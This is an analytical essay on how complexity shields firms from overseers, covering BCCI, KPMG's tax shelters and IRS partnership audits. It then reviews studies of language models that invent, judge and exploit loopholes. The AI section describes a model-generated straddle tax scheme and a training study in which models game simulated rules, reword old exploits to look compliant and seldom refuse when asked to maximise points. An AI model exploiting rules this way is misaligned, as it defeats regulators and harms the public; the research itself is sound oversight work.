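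BCCI later got into the US by lying. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a bank holding company, later called First American. The Fed already had circumstantial evidence that BCCI was behind the purchase, but it accepted false assurances from the investors and their lawyers that BCCI was neither financing nor directing it. A simpler corporate structure would not have exposed the lies, although consolidated accounts might have shown BCCI's huge loans against First American's shares.

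BCCI's split audit ended in 1987, when Price Waterhouse took over the audit of the whole group. The firm went on approving the accounts for three more years, although it had already found that Cayman staff could not identify some of the borrowers behind numbered accounts. Price Waterhouse maintains that BCCI deceived it, and several people were convicted of crimes connected with the bank. The accountancy profession's disciplinary body fined the firm £150,000 over its audits for 1987 to 1989. Accountancy Age's *BCCI* reports the firm's chairman as saying the body did not find that the firm should have rejected the accounts. The Independent says an unnamed informant pointed the auditors in the right direction.

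In spring 1990, Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that it had found evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank kept this from depositors for 15 months and tentatively agreed to let BCCI reorganise as three separate banks in three jurisdictions. It changed its mind in June 1991, when Price Waterhouse reported that it could not tell how far the frauds extended and a New York prosecutor, Robert Morgenthau, was close to indicting BCCI. Kerry and Brown credit Morgenthau, not the regulators, with bringing about BCCI's closure. A British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham criticised the Bank for relying too long on Luxembourg, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (1992).

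Complexity probably hid BCCI's fraud for many years, but the delays after 1987 were due at least as much to overseers who knew a good deal and did not act. More hours can help an auditor get through a long or tangled document, but they would not have helped either of BCCI's auditors before 1987, because neither had the right to examine the other half of the bank. Congress later closed one of the gaps in oversight by giving the Federal Reserve authority over foreign banks' US branches.

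### KPMG's sums

In 1998 the accounting firm KPMG was preparing to sell OPIS, a tax shelter that created losses on paper for wealthy people to set against their income. The law required anyone organising a tax shelter to register it with the IRS before the first sale. Ritchie (1998), in *OPIS Tax Shelter Registration*, a memorandum to the head of KPMG's tax practice, recommended that the firm not register OPIS, even assuming for the sake of argument that the law applied to it.

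KPMG would earn $360,000 from an average sale, and the maximum penalty for not registering was $31,000. Even if it were penalized on every sale, KPMG would keep $329,000, so the probability of detection in the deterrence formula hardly mattered. Ritchie added that the IRS seemed uninterested in enforcing the rule, that no competitor registered products of this kind, and that registering would put KPMG at a severe disadvantage. He also called the official guidance unclear, which is the complicated-rules explanation, but his recommendation did not depend on it.

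The memorandum is strong evidence of intent to withhold information, but it contains nothing about making OPIS harder to understand. The best source on that is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), which the Democratic staff wrote after a bipartisan investigation. It describes how OPIS and two similar products generated losses through shell companies, purported loans and "deliberately obscure investments". KPMG also restricted what its employees kept on file and used improper methods to report the transactions on tax returns. The Democratic staff found that the transactions had no purpose other than cutting tax, which would rule out business need as an explanation.

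KPMG sold OPIS and three other products to more than 350 people and earned at least $124 million from them. An IRS analysis found that 57 people who used OPIS or its predecessor had claimed $1.4 billion in losses, or about $25 million each on average. KPMG (2003) told the subcommittee that the strategies came from an earlier time and a very different regulatory environment.

Registering the scheme would have alerted the IRS to it. Without registration, the agency had to notice the pattern in individual tax returns, and by the time it published a warning covering OPIS, in August 2001, KPMG had stopped selling the shelter. However, Ritchie's calculation included only the penalties for not registering and left out client lawsuits and criminal prosecution. In 2005 KPMG admitted wrongdoing over its shelters and agreed to pay $456 million, more than three times the fees it had reported.

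### Audits of large partnerships

Investigators looked into BCCI and KPMG because they already suspected them. IRS audits of partnerships cover many more firms. A partnership pays no income tax but passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. A partner can be another partnership, so income may flow through many tiers of partnerships before it reaches anyone who owes tax on it.

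*Tax Enforcement* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the number of partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners rose from 2,979 in 2002 to 20,052 in 2019. The number of these with 20 or more tiers rose from 36 to more than 6,000, or 31% of the 2019 total.

The IRS spent an average of 345 hours on each audit of a large partnership, about nine weeks' work for one person. Audits ended on average 1,090 days after the partnership filed its return, just inside the three years the IRS normally has to demand more tax. About 81% of audits of returns for 2010 to 2018 ended without any change to the return. The table compares partnerships with corporations that had at least $100 million in assets.

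| | Large partnerships, 2010 | Large partnerships, 2018 | Large corporations, 2010 | Large corporations, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 118 | 58 | 3,408 | 1,295 |
| Share of returns audited | 1.4% | 0.3% | 25.6% | 8.6% |
| Audits ending in no change | 75% | 96% | 34% | 58% |

The 96% probably overstates the problem, because the IRS had closed only 28 of the 58 audits when GAO collected the data, and audits that find nothing are likely to close sooner.

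IRS officials attribute the decline in audit rates to tight budgets, and the figures largely support this explanation. The number of staff working on examination and collection fell by almost 30% between 2007 and 2019. Between 2010 and 2018, audits of large corporations fell by 62%, while audits of large partnerships fell by 51%. If growing complexity had been driving examiners away, audits of partnerships should have fallen faster than audits of corporations. The partnership audit rate fell so far partly because the number of large partnerships more than doubled.

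In 2010 the IRS was already auditing corporations at 18 times the rate of partnerships, a gap that a budget shortage doesn't explain. Part of the reason was that, for returns before 2018, the law required the IRS to work out how each audit adjustment affected every partner, and a large partnership could have thousands. Congress then shifted some of this work to the taxpayer. The IRS can now normally collect from the partnership itself, which does most of the allocation of the adjustment among its partners.

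It is also unclear why so many audits end in no change. GAO suggests that the IRS may be choosing the wrong returns or may not know how to find the problems in the right ones. If it is choosing badly, the partnerships it audits may have paid what they owed. If it can't find the problems, complexity is a likely reason, since IRS staff in all four of GAO's discussion groups described complex structures as a challenge. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how much noncompliance there is among partnerships the IRS doesn't audit, and the IRS has never taken a representative sample to develop its current selection models.

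The growth in tiers is also ambiguous. GAO counts every link, however small the stake, so a partnership that buys 0.1% of a fund with 19 tiers then has 20 itself. Most large partnerships are in finance or property, where funds often invest in other funds, so some of the increase must come from ordinary investment. However, the IRS said in an internal assessment that tax advisers may believe partnerships face less enforcement, which could have encouraged clients to use them to avoid tax.

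### The newest figures

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, used a wider group of partnerships, those with at least $10 million in assets. These partnerships filed 140,577 returns for 2011 and 334,686 for 2023, while the share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026). The 2023 share should rise somewhat, because the IRS can still open audits of that year's returns.

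The IRS had hoped to reach 1% for 2026 with the money Congress gave it in 2022. Congress has since cut that funding from $79.4 billion to about $26 billion. The unit that examines partnerships and similar businesses had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year.

A partnership can escape examination without complexity. Its assets and debts on the last day of one tax year should match those on the first day of the next, or it must attach an explanation. In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships that had not explained why their figures did not match. Of these, 163 did not reply and another 182 sent answers that the IRS rejected. In April 2024, officials decided not to examine any of them because they lacked staff and had too little time before the legal deadline. A computer could find the mismatch by comparing two columns of numbers,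 so the obstacle was a lack of capacity, made worse by a slow procedure that duplicated work.

Evidence conflicts on what examiners find when they change a return. GAO reports that when audits of large partnerships changed reported income, they lowered it by $264,000 on average, though this figure excludes effects on the partners' own returns. TIGTA cites a 2024 study, in which the IRS took part, that found average adjustments at complex partnerships were eight times those at large corporations and that each dollar spent examining complex partnerships brought in $20. The studies may have defined their partnerships differently. If the second is right, complex partnerships are hiding a good deal of income that examiners can find, and the IRS is losing money by not examining more of them.

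### What random audits miss

The IRS audits a random sample of individual taxpayers to estimate how much tax people evade, which avoids the problem of examining only suspicious returns. Guyton, Langetieg, Reck and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, found that even these audits miss much of the evasion by the rich. They compared the results with data from other enforcement work, including a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts. Some people who admitted to such accounts had been through a random audit not long before, and in more than nine out of ten of those audits the examiner had not found the account.

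Random audits also missed much of the evasion through partnerships and other businesses that pass their income to their owners. After correcting for what the audits missed, Guyton and colleagues estimate that people in the bottom half by income fail to report about 7% of their income, and those in the top 1% more than 20%. About six percentage points of the top 1%'s figure are sophisticated evasion that random audits did not detect. This estimate depends on how much evasion the researchers assume lies behind each case they could observe.

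In their model, hiding income well has a fixed cost. To use invented figures, someone who evades $5,000 in tax won't pay $50,000 for a structure that conceals it, but someone who evades $5 million might. High earners also face more audits, which gives them more reason to pay for concealment. Raising the audit rate without improving examiners' ability to detect income hidden this way could therefore lead some taxpayers to hide their income better instead of reporting it.

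Neither gap shows an examiner studying a complicated structure and failing to understand it. Foreign accounts stayed hidden because banks abroad kept them secret. With partnerships, the examiner of an individual's return usually didn't go on to audit the business that the income came from. Tiers make that omission more likely, because each one adds another return to obtain and read, perhaps from a different year. According to TIGTA, the IRS warns that it may underestimate unpaid tax on partnership income for this kind of reason.

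### Flooding an agency with information

Tax examiners can choose whom to audit, but an agency writing a rule can't choose which comments to read. Wagner's theory of information capture explains why American law encourages companies to send agencies more than they can absorb. One reason, as the first section explained, is that companies raise every possible objection to protect their right to sue. There are others:

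- An agency has to respond to every significant comment, and a court can overturn the rule if it doesn't. An extra argument therefore costs the agency work and the company almost nothing.
- The law sets no general limit on the length of a comment and no penalty for padding it.
- The agency protects itself in court by publishing long, technical explanations of its own, which are then harder for everyone else to read.

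Suppose manufacturers submit 2,000 pages of technical comments on a proposed rule. At six minutes a page, a charity would need 200 hours to read them, and it might decide to spend its only engineer's time on something else. The agency would then hear from only one side, even if nobody intended that. Judges often assume that opponents will point out each other's errors, but this safeguard fails if one side has dropped out.

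Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters looked for signs of such an imbalance in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). They studied 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules limiting emissions of toxic air pollutants from particular industries. Before the EPA proposed the rules, industry had more than a hundred times as many recorded informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. Industry also sent about four-fifths of the formal comments, and public-interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. Most of the significant changes the EPA made after the comment period weakened the rules.

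These counts show who took part, but not whether anyone wrote more than they needed to. Industry had legitimate reasons to contact the EPA so often, because the Clean Air Act requires the agency to base its minimum standard for existing plants on what the cleanest 12% already achieve, and the companies hold most of the data about that. Public-interest groups may have stayed away because they had little money or cared more about other rules. An agency that expects to compromise may also propose a stricter rule than it wants, and some of the changes that weakened the rule could have corrected mistakes in the proposal.

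Other research casts doubt on the idea that procedure overwhelms agencies. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined US Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found little evidence that legal requirements had seriously slowed them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because an agency can finish a rule on time and still have heard mainly from one side.

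The air-toxics study is therefore good evidence that participation was lopsided, but weaker evidence that excess information caused it. A better test would compare rules with similar stakes but different volumes of technical comment, and check whether public-interest groups withdrew as the volume grew. This test may become more important if AI makes long technical submissions easier to write.

### Making taxpayers disclose their schemes

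After the shelter scandals, rule-makers tried to change the calculation in Ritchie's memorandum. In 2003 the Treasury and the IRS finalised regulations that required taxpayers to disclose certain kinds of transaction and advisers to keep lists of the clients who used them. According to *Revised Tax Shelter Regulations*, a memorandum from the law firm Simpson Thacher, the agencies soon limited taxpayers' ability to avoid penalties by relying on lawyers' opinions, which KPMG had used to sell its products.

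In 2004 Congress replaced the registration requirement with a duty on advisers to disclose the schemes, and raised the penalties. An adviser who fails to disclose now owes $50,000. If the IRS has already listed the scheme as abusive, the adviser owes $200,000 or half the fees, whichever is greater. That share rises to three-quarters if the failure was intentional.

On an average OPIS sale, the maximum penalty would have risen from $31,000 to $270,000, still below the $360,000 fee. Before the IRS listed the scheme, the penalty would have been only $50,000. Other penalties could also apply. Congress also extended the time limit for taxing listed schemes that nobody has disclosed, so taxpayers can no longer count on examiners running out of time.

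The disclosures are useful only if the IRS has staff to read them, and it must identify a scheme before it can list it. Listing has become slower. In 2022 the US Tax Court set aside the IRS's listing of certain deals in which investors claimed inflated deductions for giving up the right to develop land, because the IRS had not invited public comments first. The IRS finished a replacement rule in October 2024, nearly eight years after the original notice. Since the IRS now has to take comments on such rules, promoters can use the procedure that Wagner describes.

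In 2010 Congress also wrote the economic-substance doctrine, which courts had developed over decades, into the tax code. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction counts for tax only if, apart from its federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose. This can save an examiner much of the work. If a taxpayer borrows $20 million, passes it through six companies and gets it all back within two months, the examiner doesn't need to find the step that broke a rule. It may be enough to show that the taxpayer's economic position was the same at the end as at the start, apart from a $20 million loss on his tax return.

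A taxpayer whose transaction fails the test owes the unpaid tax plus a penalty of 20% of that tax, or 40% if he did not disclose the relevant facts. Good intentions and legal advice are no defence. Suppose the $20 million loss saves $7 million in tax. If the taxpayer disclosed nothing and the IRS catches him, he must repay the $7 million and a penalty of $2.8 million. Leaving aside fees, interest and the risk of prosecution, the scheme is profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above 71%. The doctrine makes a complicated scheme easier to defeat once an examiner is reviewing it, but with audit rates below 1% for large partnerships, most schemes that use them may never reach an examiner.

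## Experiments with AI that finds loopholes and checks them

When an examiner reaches a suspicious scheme, someone still has to work out whether it is legal. Language models could do part of that work, but tax advisers can use the same models to invent schemes. Few experiments have measured how well models do each job, and the most detailed one used real tax shelters.

### Inventing and judging tax strategies

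For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme collected 36 known ways of cutting US tax. They took 29 from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions and the rest from court decisions, an IRS news release and two well-publicised drafting flaws in the 2017 tax law. These sources leave out the details because the IRS doesn't want to publish instructions. An expert needed at least nine hours to turn each strategy into a sequence of steps and verify it.

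In one strategy, a foreigner owns an asset that has a tax cost of $100 but is now worth $20. The aim is to pass it through a trust so that a US taxpayer can claim the $80 loss. For every strategy, the researchers also wrote a replacement step that made it fail. In the trust example, the replacement gives a key power over the trust to the foreigner instead of the US taxpayer, so the taxpayer's bill doesn't fall.

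To test whether AI could invent strategies, Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the relevant extracts of law, the facts and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert graded each answer from 0 to 3. A strategy earned a 3 if it worked under the law supplied and made basic commercial sense, even if it differed from the known one. o1-preview produced 11 such strategies out of 36, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven.

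The models would probably succeed less often unaided, because a real adviser would first have to find the right provisions among hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law. But each model had only one attempt at each problem, while an adviser can ask repeatedly and needs only one answer that works.

To test how well AI checks strategies, the researchers used newer models from 2025, along with Llama 3.3, a weaker model, as a baseline. They asked whether each strategy was viable, meaning it had a reasonable basis in law even if a court might reject it. A taxpayer who discloses a strategy that meets this standard may avoid penalties. The table also shows how closely each model's grades for the 2024 models' strategies matched the expert's. A rank correlation of 1 means both put the strategies in the same order, and 0 means their orders were unrelated.

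| | Real strategies called viable | Broken strategies called viable | Rank correlation with the expert's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | Not given |

An expert would have rejected every broken strategy, but the models often made unwarranted assumptions about the facts that let the strategy succeed. Blair-Stanek and colleagues had already rewritten the broken steps until o3, Gemini and Claude no longer called any of them correct, which is a stricter standard than calling them viable. This made the flaws unusually plain, so these models might miss more of them in schemes that nobody had edited for clarity.

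These error rates would matter a lot to an agency searching for new shelters, because most candidates would be worthless. Suppose a program generates 1,000 strategies, of which 100 are viable. At o3's rates, it would pass about 97 of the viable strategies and 300 of the others, so about three-quarters of the strategies sent to the agency's lawyers would be false alarms. An adviser using the same program would face the same false alarms, but he could stop at the first strategy his own lawyer approved.

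The models' grades matched the expert's less closely for whole strategies than for single steps. When the researchers removed one step from a strategy and asked a model to supply it, another model's grades for the answers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the expert's. For complete strategies, the highest correlation was 0.48. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the lowest grade, and it graded half the strategies more generously than the expert did.

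The experiment gave its checkers a big advantage over an IRS examiner, because each model saw the scheme as a short list of steps next to the law the scheme relied on. An examiner has to reconstruct the steps from tax returns and bank records, and may not know which law the taxpayer had in mind. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can judge a scheme that someone has already uncovered, not whether it would uncover one itself.

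### An apparently new strategy

One of o1-preview's 11 successes seems to have been new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several participants pool their money, and a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one gains whatever the other loses.

Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet loses $10 million while the other gains $10 million (invented figures). The fund closes the losing bet first, giving the taxpayer $9 million of the loss. The other participants then add money until the taxpayer owns only 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, giving the taxpayer $1 million of the gain. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer reports a net loss of $8 million. Congress restricted the use of straddles to create losses, but closing both bets in the same year avoids the restriction. The other participants take most of the gain, so the scheme presumably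 works only if they pay little tax on it.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found nothing suggesting this strategy. They can't rule out that o1-preview saw a private tax plan in its training data, although advisers guard such plans closely.

In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), a later article for tax specialists, the same researchers called the strategy "probably a loser in court." They said that the taxpayer would probably have to report it to the IRS, so it posed little danger to the Treasury, though they still described it as a wake-up call. A top grade in the experiment therefore didn't mean that a strategy would survive a challenge. The economic-substance doctrine looks like an obvious ground for a challenge, since the fund's two bets cancel out.

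Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that people who use merely viable strategies hope to avoid an audit, as most of KPMG's clients presumably did. The team published only five of the 36 strategies, partly to avoid helping people who want to use AI to create new ones, and shared the full set with researchers at the IRS.

### Turning the law into code

A program could check strategies more reliably if it calculated the tax instead of judging an argument. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles translated a selection of corporate and tax rules into code. Their program searched for ways to arrange a multinational's subsidiaries in the US, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda, and calculated the profit left after tax for each arrangement.

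The companies earned the same revenue from customers under every arrangement, so their profit should have been roughly the same too. Instead it rose in sharp steps, and the most profitable arrangements relied heavily on two provisions of Dutch tax law that were part of the "Dutch sandwich", a scheme real multinationals used to avoid billions in tax.

Checking takes almost no extra computation in this design, because the program that finds an arrangement has already computed its tax. Writing the code takes far more work. Fratrič and colleagues also selected the laws to illustrate a scheme they already knew. Their result shows that a search can recover a known loophole once the right rules are in the program, but not that it can find an unknown one in a whole tax code.

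### Flaws planted in statutes

Examiners and legislators also need to notice when a few words in a long document defeat its purpose. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) tested models on this by planting flaws in existing legislation. Volunteer lawyers spent three to ten hours writing each puzzle. They picked a law they knew well, found a clause the rest depended on, and changed it so that it still looked sensible but no longer worked. In one puzzle, slightly narrower definitions meant the law no longer covered conduct most people would expect to be illegal.

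The models received an abridged version of the original legislation together with the altered act, and had to identify any serious failure and explain its consequences. Another model graded their answers against the lawyers' explanations, and agreed with human graders on all 25 answers used to test it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10% of the answers right, the highest score. o3 got 6.7%, and the other four models scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. The margin of error on the best score was 13.5 percentage points, so the ranking means little. The models had the original wording to compare with, so they probably had trouble seeing why a change mattered rather than finding it.

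Sadler and Sherburn say that the models did much worse than human experts would, but they didn't test any lawyers who hadn't written the puzzles. The scoring also accepted only one answer for each puzzle, so a model that found a different, genuine flaw would have got no credit. Both choices may understate how useful the models would be. The abridgement has the opposite effect, because it removed most of the pages where a real flaw could be.

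All six models came out in spring 2025 or earlier, and newer models do much better on most reasoning tests. The 10% figure is a baseline for later comparisons and weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

### Training a model on simulated rules

In these experiments, researchers told the models what to look for. A model might also find loopholes without being asked, as a side effect of training it to get good results. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, the legal scholar Shapiro (2026) argues that machines that take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them can find the loopholes before lawyers do.

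Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed, leaving out the fixes. Another 20 were invented institutions, each with a deliberate loophole, and the last 20 moved the same institutions into fictional worlds such as a magical academy.

The main model was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can retrain it. In each round of training:

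1. The model read the rules, its role and a scoring system, and wrote six plans. Nothing told it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved and how many points they would earn, using a list of actions and consequences that the first model couldn't see.
3. Plans that broke a rule earned nothing. Training adjusted the model to write more plans like the highest-scoring ones.
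4. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a new rule to close it, and the next round began with the longer rule book.

After ten rounds the model had written 60 plans for each set of rules. Liu and colleagues then checked how many of the real fixes these plans had anticipated. They compared training with three methods that also had 60 attempts but left the model unchanged. The first was simply to ask the model 60 times, the second was to ask it repeatedly while showing it the growing rule book, and the third was to repeatedly combine and alter the best plans so far.

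| Share of known fixes anticipated | Real regulations | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Asking 60 times | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Asking with the growing rule book | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining the best plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the trained model's 61% on real regulations, which was the best result there. But the untrained model reached 54% by trying 60 times, and it beat the trained model in the fictional worlds. Most of the ability to find these loopholes was evidently present before training.

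Some of that ability could be memory, because the real loopholes appear in news reports and policy documents that may have been in the model's training data. In the rules on drug patents, its plans led to fixes in roughly the order of the actual reforms, starting with a 2003 law, then a 2013 Supreme Court decision, then proposals that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method can anticipate reform, but a model trained on accounts of that history might produce the same order. Memory can't explain the results in the fictional worlds so easily, although the researchers built those loopholes from well-known types, such as behaviour that stops just short of a threshold.

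Training may still teach something general. A model trained only on the real regulations beat models trained directly on the other two sets by more than 15 percentage points. But that comparison used the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates the result. Liu and colleagues also repeated the training with four smaller models, which anticipated between 46% and 52% of the real fixes.

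Matches were scored fairly generously. For the rules on airline tickets, one plan counted as exploiting nine of the ten loopholes that later fixes closed. It advised travellers to consider "hidden city" tickets, where they get off at a stopover because the longer journey is cheaper, and to carry only hand luggage, compare fuel surcharges and avoid using their frequent-flyer accounts. Much of this is ordinary advice for finding cheap flights. The model that judged the matches agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, but the two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83.

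The model was worse at recognising loopholes than at using them. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review plans that training had produced, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It caught the ones with an obvious legal or ethical problem and tended to miss those that depended on unclear procedures or on how several rules interacted. Refusals also offered little protection, because the untrained model often refused a blunt request to hack a system but almost never refused when asked to score as many points as possible.

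### Whether the patches kept up

To see whether new rules would eventually stop the exploits, Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds for five sets of real rules.

| | Loopholes found | Rules added | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 0% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 0% |
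| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that finding loopholes and closing them becomes an endless contest. New loopholes kept appearing, and many late plans reused an earlier trick, reworded so that it seemed to comply with the new rules. The new rules often blocked the particular way a plan had earned its points but left the underlying weakness in place.

Their figures also allow a more hopeful reading. Scores peaked early in four of the five cases and then fell, so the loopholes found later were worth less. By the last round almost no plan passed, presumably because nearly all broke one of the added rules. If that round still had six plans per case, only one of the 30 passed.

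Keeping up, however, added 58 clauses to the rules on drug patents. Real regulators who responded this way would give every firm a longer and more complicated rule book, including firms that had never looked for a loophole. They would also cause some of the complexity that firms can later blame on complicated rules.

The rule-maker's job was much easier in the simulation than in real enforcement. The rule-maker saw every plan in full and closed each loophole before the next round, whereas the IRS's rule on land deductions took years. No plan was disguised, and detection didn't depend on an audit that might never happen. But the simulation also left out some of a real authority's strengths, such as courts that can look past a rule's wording to its purpose, as judges do with the economic-substance doctrine.

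Multiplying the penalties in the simulation by as much as 20 delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many of the known fixes the plans anticipated. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because the model could lose only points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the same method to test a rule before it takes effect, though experts would have to verify anything it found. About 91% of the trained model's plans for real regulations matched a known fix. But a draft rule has no list of known fixes to compare with, and the researchers couldn't say how many of the unmatched plans were new loopholes and how many were mistakes.

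### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the tax study or the planted-flaw test with 2026 models. The closest substitute is *Tax Agent Bench* (2026, updated in September), from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It gives models 193 research questions like those corporate tax departments handle, lets them search for sources, and has another model grade the answers against checklists written by tax professionals.

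Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 77.6%, but it satisfied every item on the checklist for only 49.2% of the questions, and no other model did so more often. The questions are about what the law requires, so a good score doesn't show that a model could invent a shelter or see through one. The results do suggest that the best current models still make partial mistakes that would matter to an examiner.

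Vals AI found that 12 of the 18 models scored zero on one published question about state taxes, and that 11 of those 12 failed the same essential check. An agency that asked several models for a second opinion could therefore get the same wrong answer from most of them. The experts' reference answers met every requirement in an average of 601 words, while the three most accurate models averaged between 2,366 and 2,757 words. Someone verifying the models' answers would have about four times as much to read, although nobody had tried to make them hard to follow.

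In *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026) report that GPT-5.5 earned grades from A+ to B+ on eight law exams, compared with A+ to B for o3 a year earlier. They call this performance good but "far short of superhuman". Exam questions state all the relevant facts, but a taxpayer with something to hide would not.

### Models that read company filings

In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used ChatGPT to summarise the management's discussion sections of annual reports and the transcripts of earnings calls. The summaries were far shorter and amplified the original tone, whether positive or negative. A summary's tone also explained the share price's reaction better than the full document's tone did. They measured "bloat" as the share of text removed by summarising, and found that companies with more bloated disclosures had less efficient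 share prices and wider gaps between what different investors knew.

For investors, this is good evidence that much of the text in filings is padding and that a model can remove it cheaply. The evidence is much weaker for overseers, because a share price reacts to a document's main message, while an examiner is often looking for one sentence that the company would prefer to leave unnoticed, such as a guarantee to a special purpose vehicle. A summary can convey the main message accurately and still omit that sentence. The planted-flaw test is closer to the examiner's task, and the models did badly at it. A summary also can't recover what a company left out, so it would have revealed nothing about Lehman's Repo 105.

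Firms change what they write when they know that machines will read it. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses download records from the SEC's website to estimate how many of each company's readers were computer programs. Companies with more of these readers made their filings easier for programs to process. Many programs judge a filing's tone by counting negative words. After Loughran and McDonald published a list in 2011 of words that are negative in a financial context, companies with many machine readers also cut back on those words, compared with words that only an older, general dictionary counted as negative.

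Business need and complicated rules can't easily explain the change, since neither would lead a company to avoid particular words just after researchers had listed them. This isn't obfuscation, because the filings didn't become harder to understand. Companies made their text easier for programs to read while making the programs' output less informative.

An overseer that scored filings with a published formula could expect the same response. Keeping the criteria secret may protect the overseer less if it relies on commercial language models, because a company could run its drafts through the same models and reword whatever they flagged.

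### AI inside the IRS

The IRS already uses AI in enforcement. It had 126 AI applications in March 2026, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO figures in PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). About 61% were still in development. Some applications score returns for the risk of unpaid tax, and complex partnerships are among the priorities. Examiners can also use generative AI to draft requests for information and audit reports.

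The Treasury's inventory, published in January, listed only 61 uses of AI at the IRS, so the total depends on what counts as a use. According to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, only two of the tools already in use involved fraud. One generates artificial data for testing systems and simulating fraud cases, and the other combines the results of several models to flag possible fraud for a person to review.

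A newer pilot is closer to the work the IRS was unable to do in its partnership cases. Jim Clifford, an IRS official, said in November 2026 that the agency wants a tool that reads a taxpayer's reply, summarises it, builds a case and passes it to an employee, who makes the decision (FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* gives no launch date). The pilot concerns fraud in general, including identity theft, but a tool that prepared cases might have let the IRS examine some of the large partnerships whose explanations for mismatched balance sheets it rejected and then did not pursue for lack of staff.

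The tax study points to a risk in this arrangement. The models in that study tended to accept strategies that sounded reasonable, and a reply from a large partnership's lawyers will nearly always sound reasonable. An employee who saw only the summary might never learn which questions the reply had avoided.

The IRS also has fewer people to build and supervise these tools. Its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, and its research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Neither PYMNTS nor FedScoop reports how much additional tax the tools have found, or how often employees overrule them.

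## Whether AI makes complexity cheap to produce but costly to understand

Taxpayers and their advisers can use AI as easily as the IRS can. If they gain more from it than the agency does, complexity could become a much better way of escaping scrutiny. The argument that this will happen has five premises:

1. AI pushes production cost towards zero.
2. Understanding cost does not fall as fast.
3. Overseers lack AI as good as the firms' AI, or may not rely on it.
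4. The law obliges overseers to process whatever they receive.
5. Complex schemes used to need many lawyers and accountants, any of whom could refuse to help or tell the authorities, whereas an obedient AI does what the firm asks.

Suppose an overseer has 10,000 review hours a year and receives 1,000 filings that each take ten hours to understand, so it can examine them all. If AI then makes filings easier to write and 20,000 arrive, the overseer can either spend half an hour on each or examine 1,000 properly and leave 19,000 unread.

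The table assumes that the overseer properly examines as many filings as it can, that a proper examination finds 60% of breaches, and that a breach earns the firm $10 million. In the last column, the overseer's AI instantly does nine of the ten hours of work on each filing, but a person must still spend an hour checking the result and taking responsibility for it.

| | 1,000 filings | 20,000 filings | 20,000 filings, overseer has AI |
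|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours needed | 10,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Share examined properly | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of detecting a breach | 60% | 3% | 30% |
| Penalty needed to deter it | $17m | $333m | $33m |

If an overseer spends ten hours on each filing and one of those hours has to be human work, even a perfect AI can't make the overseer more than ten times faster. To keep up with 20 times as many filings, the overseer would have to cut the human work to 30 minutes per filing.

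### How cheap complexity is getting

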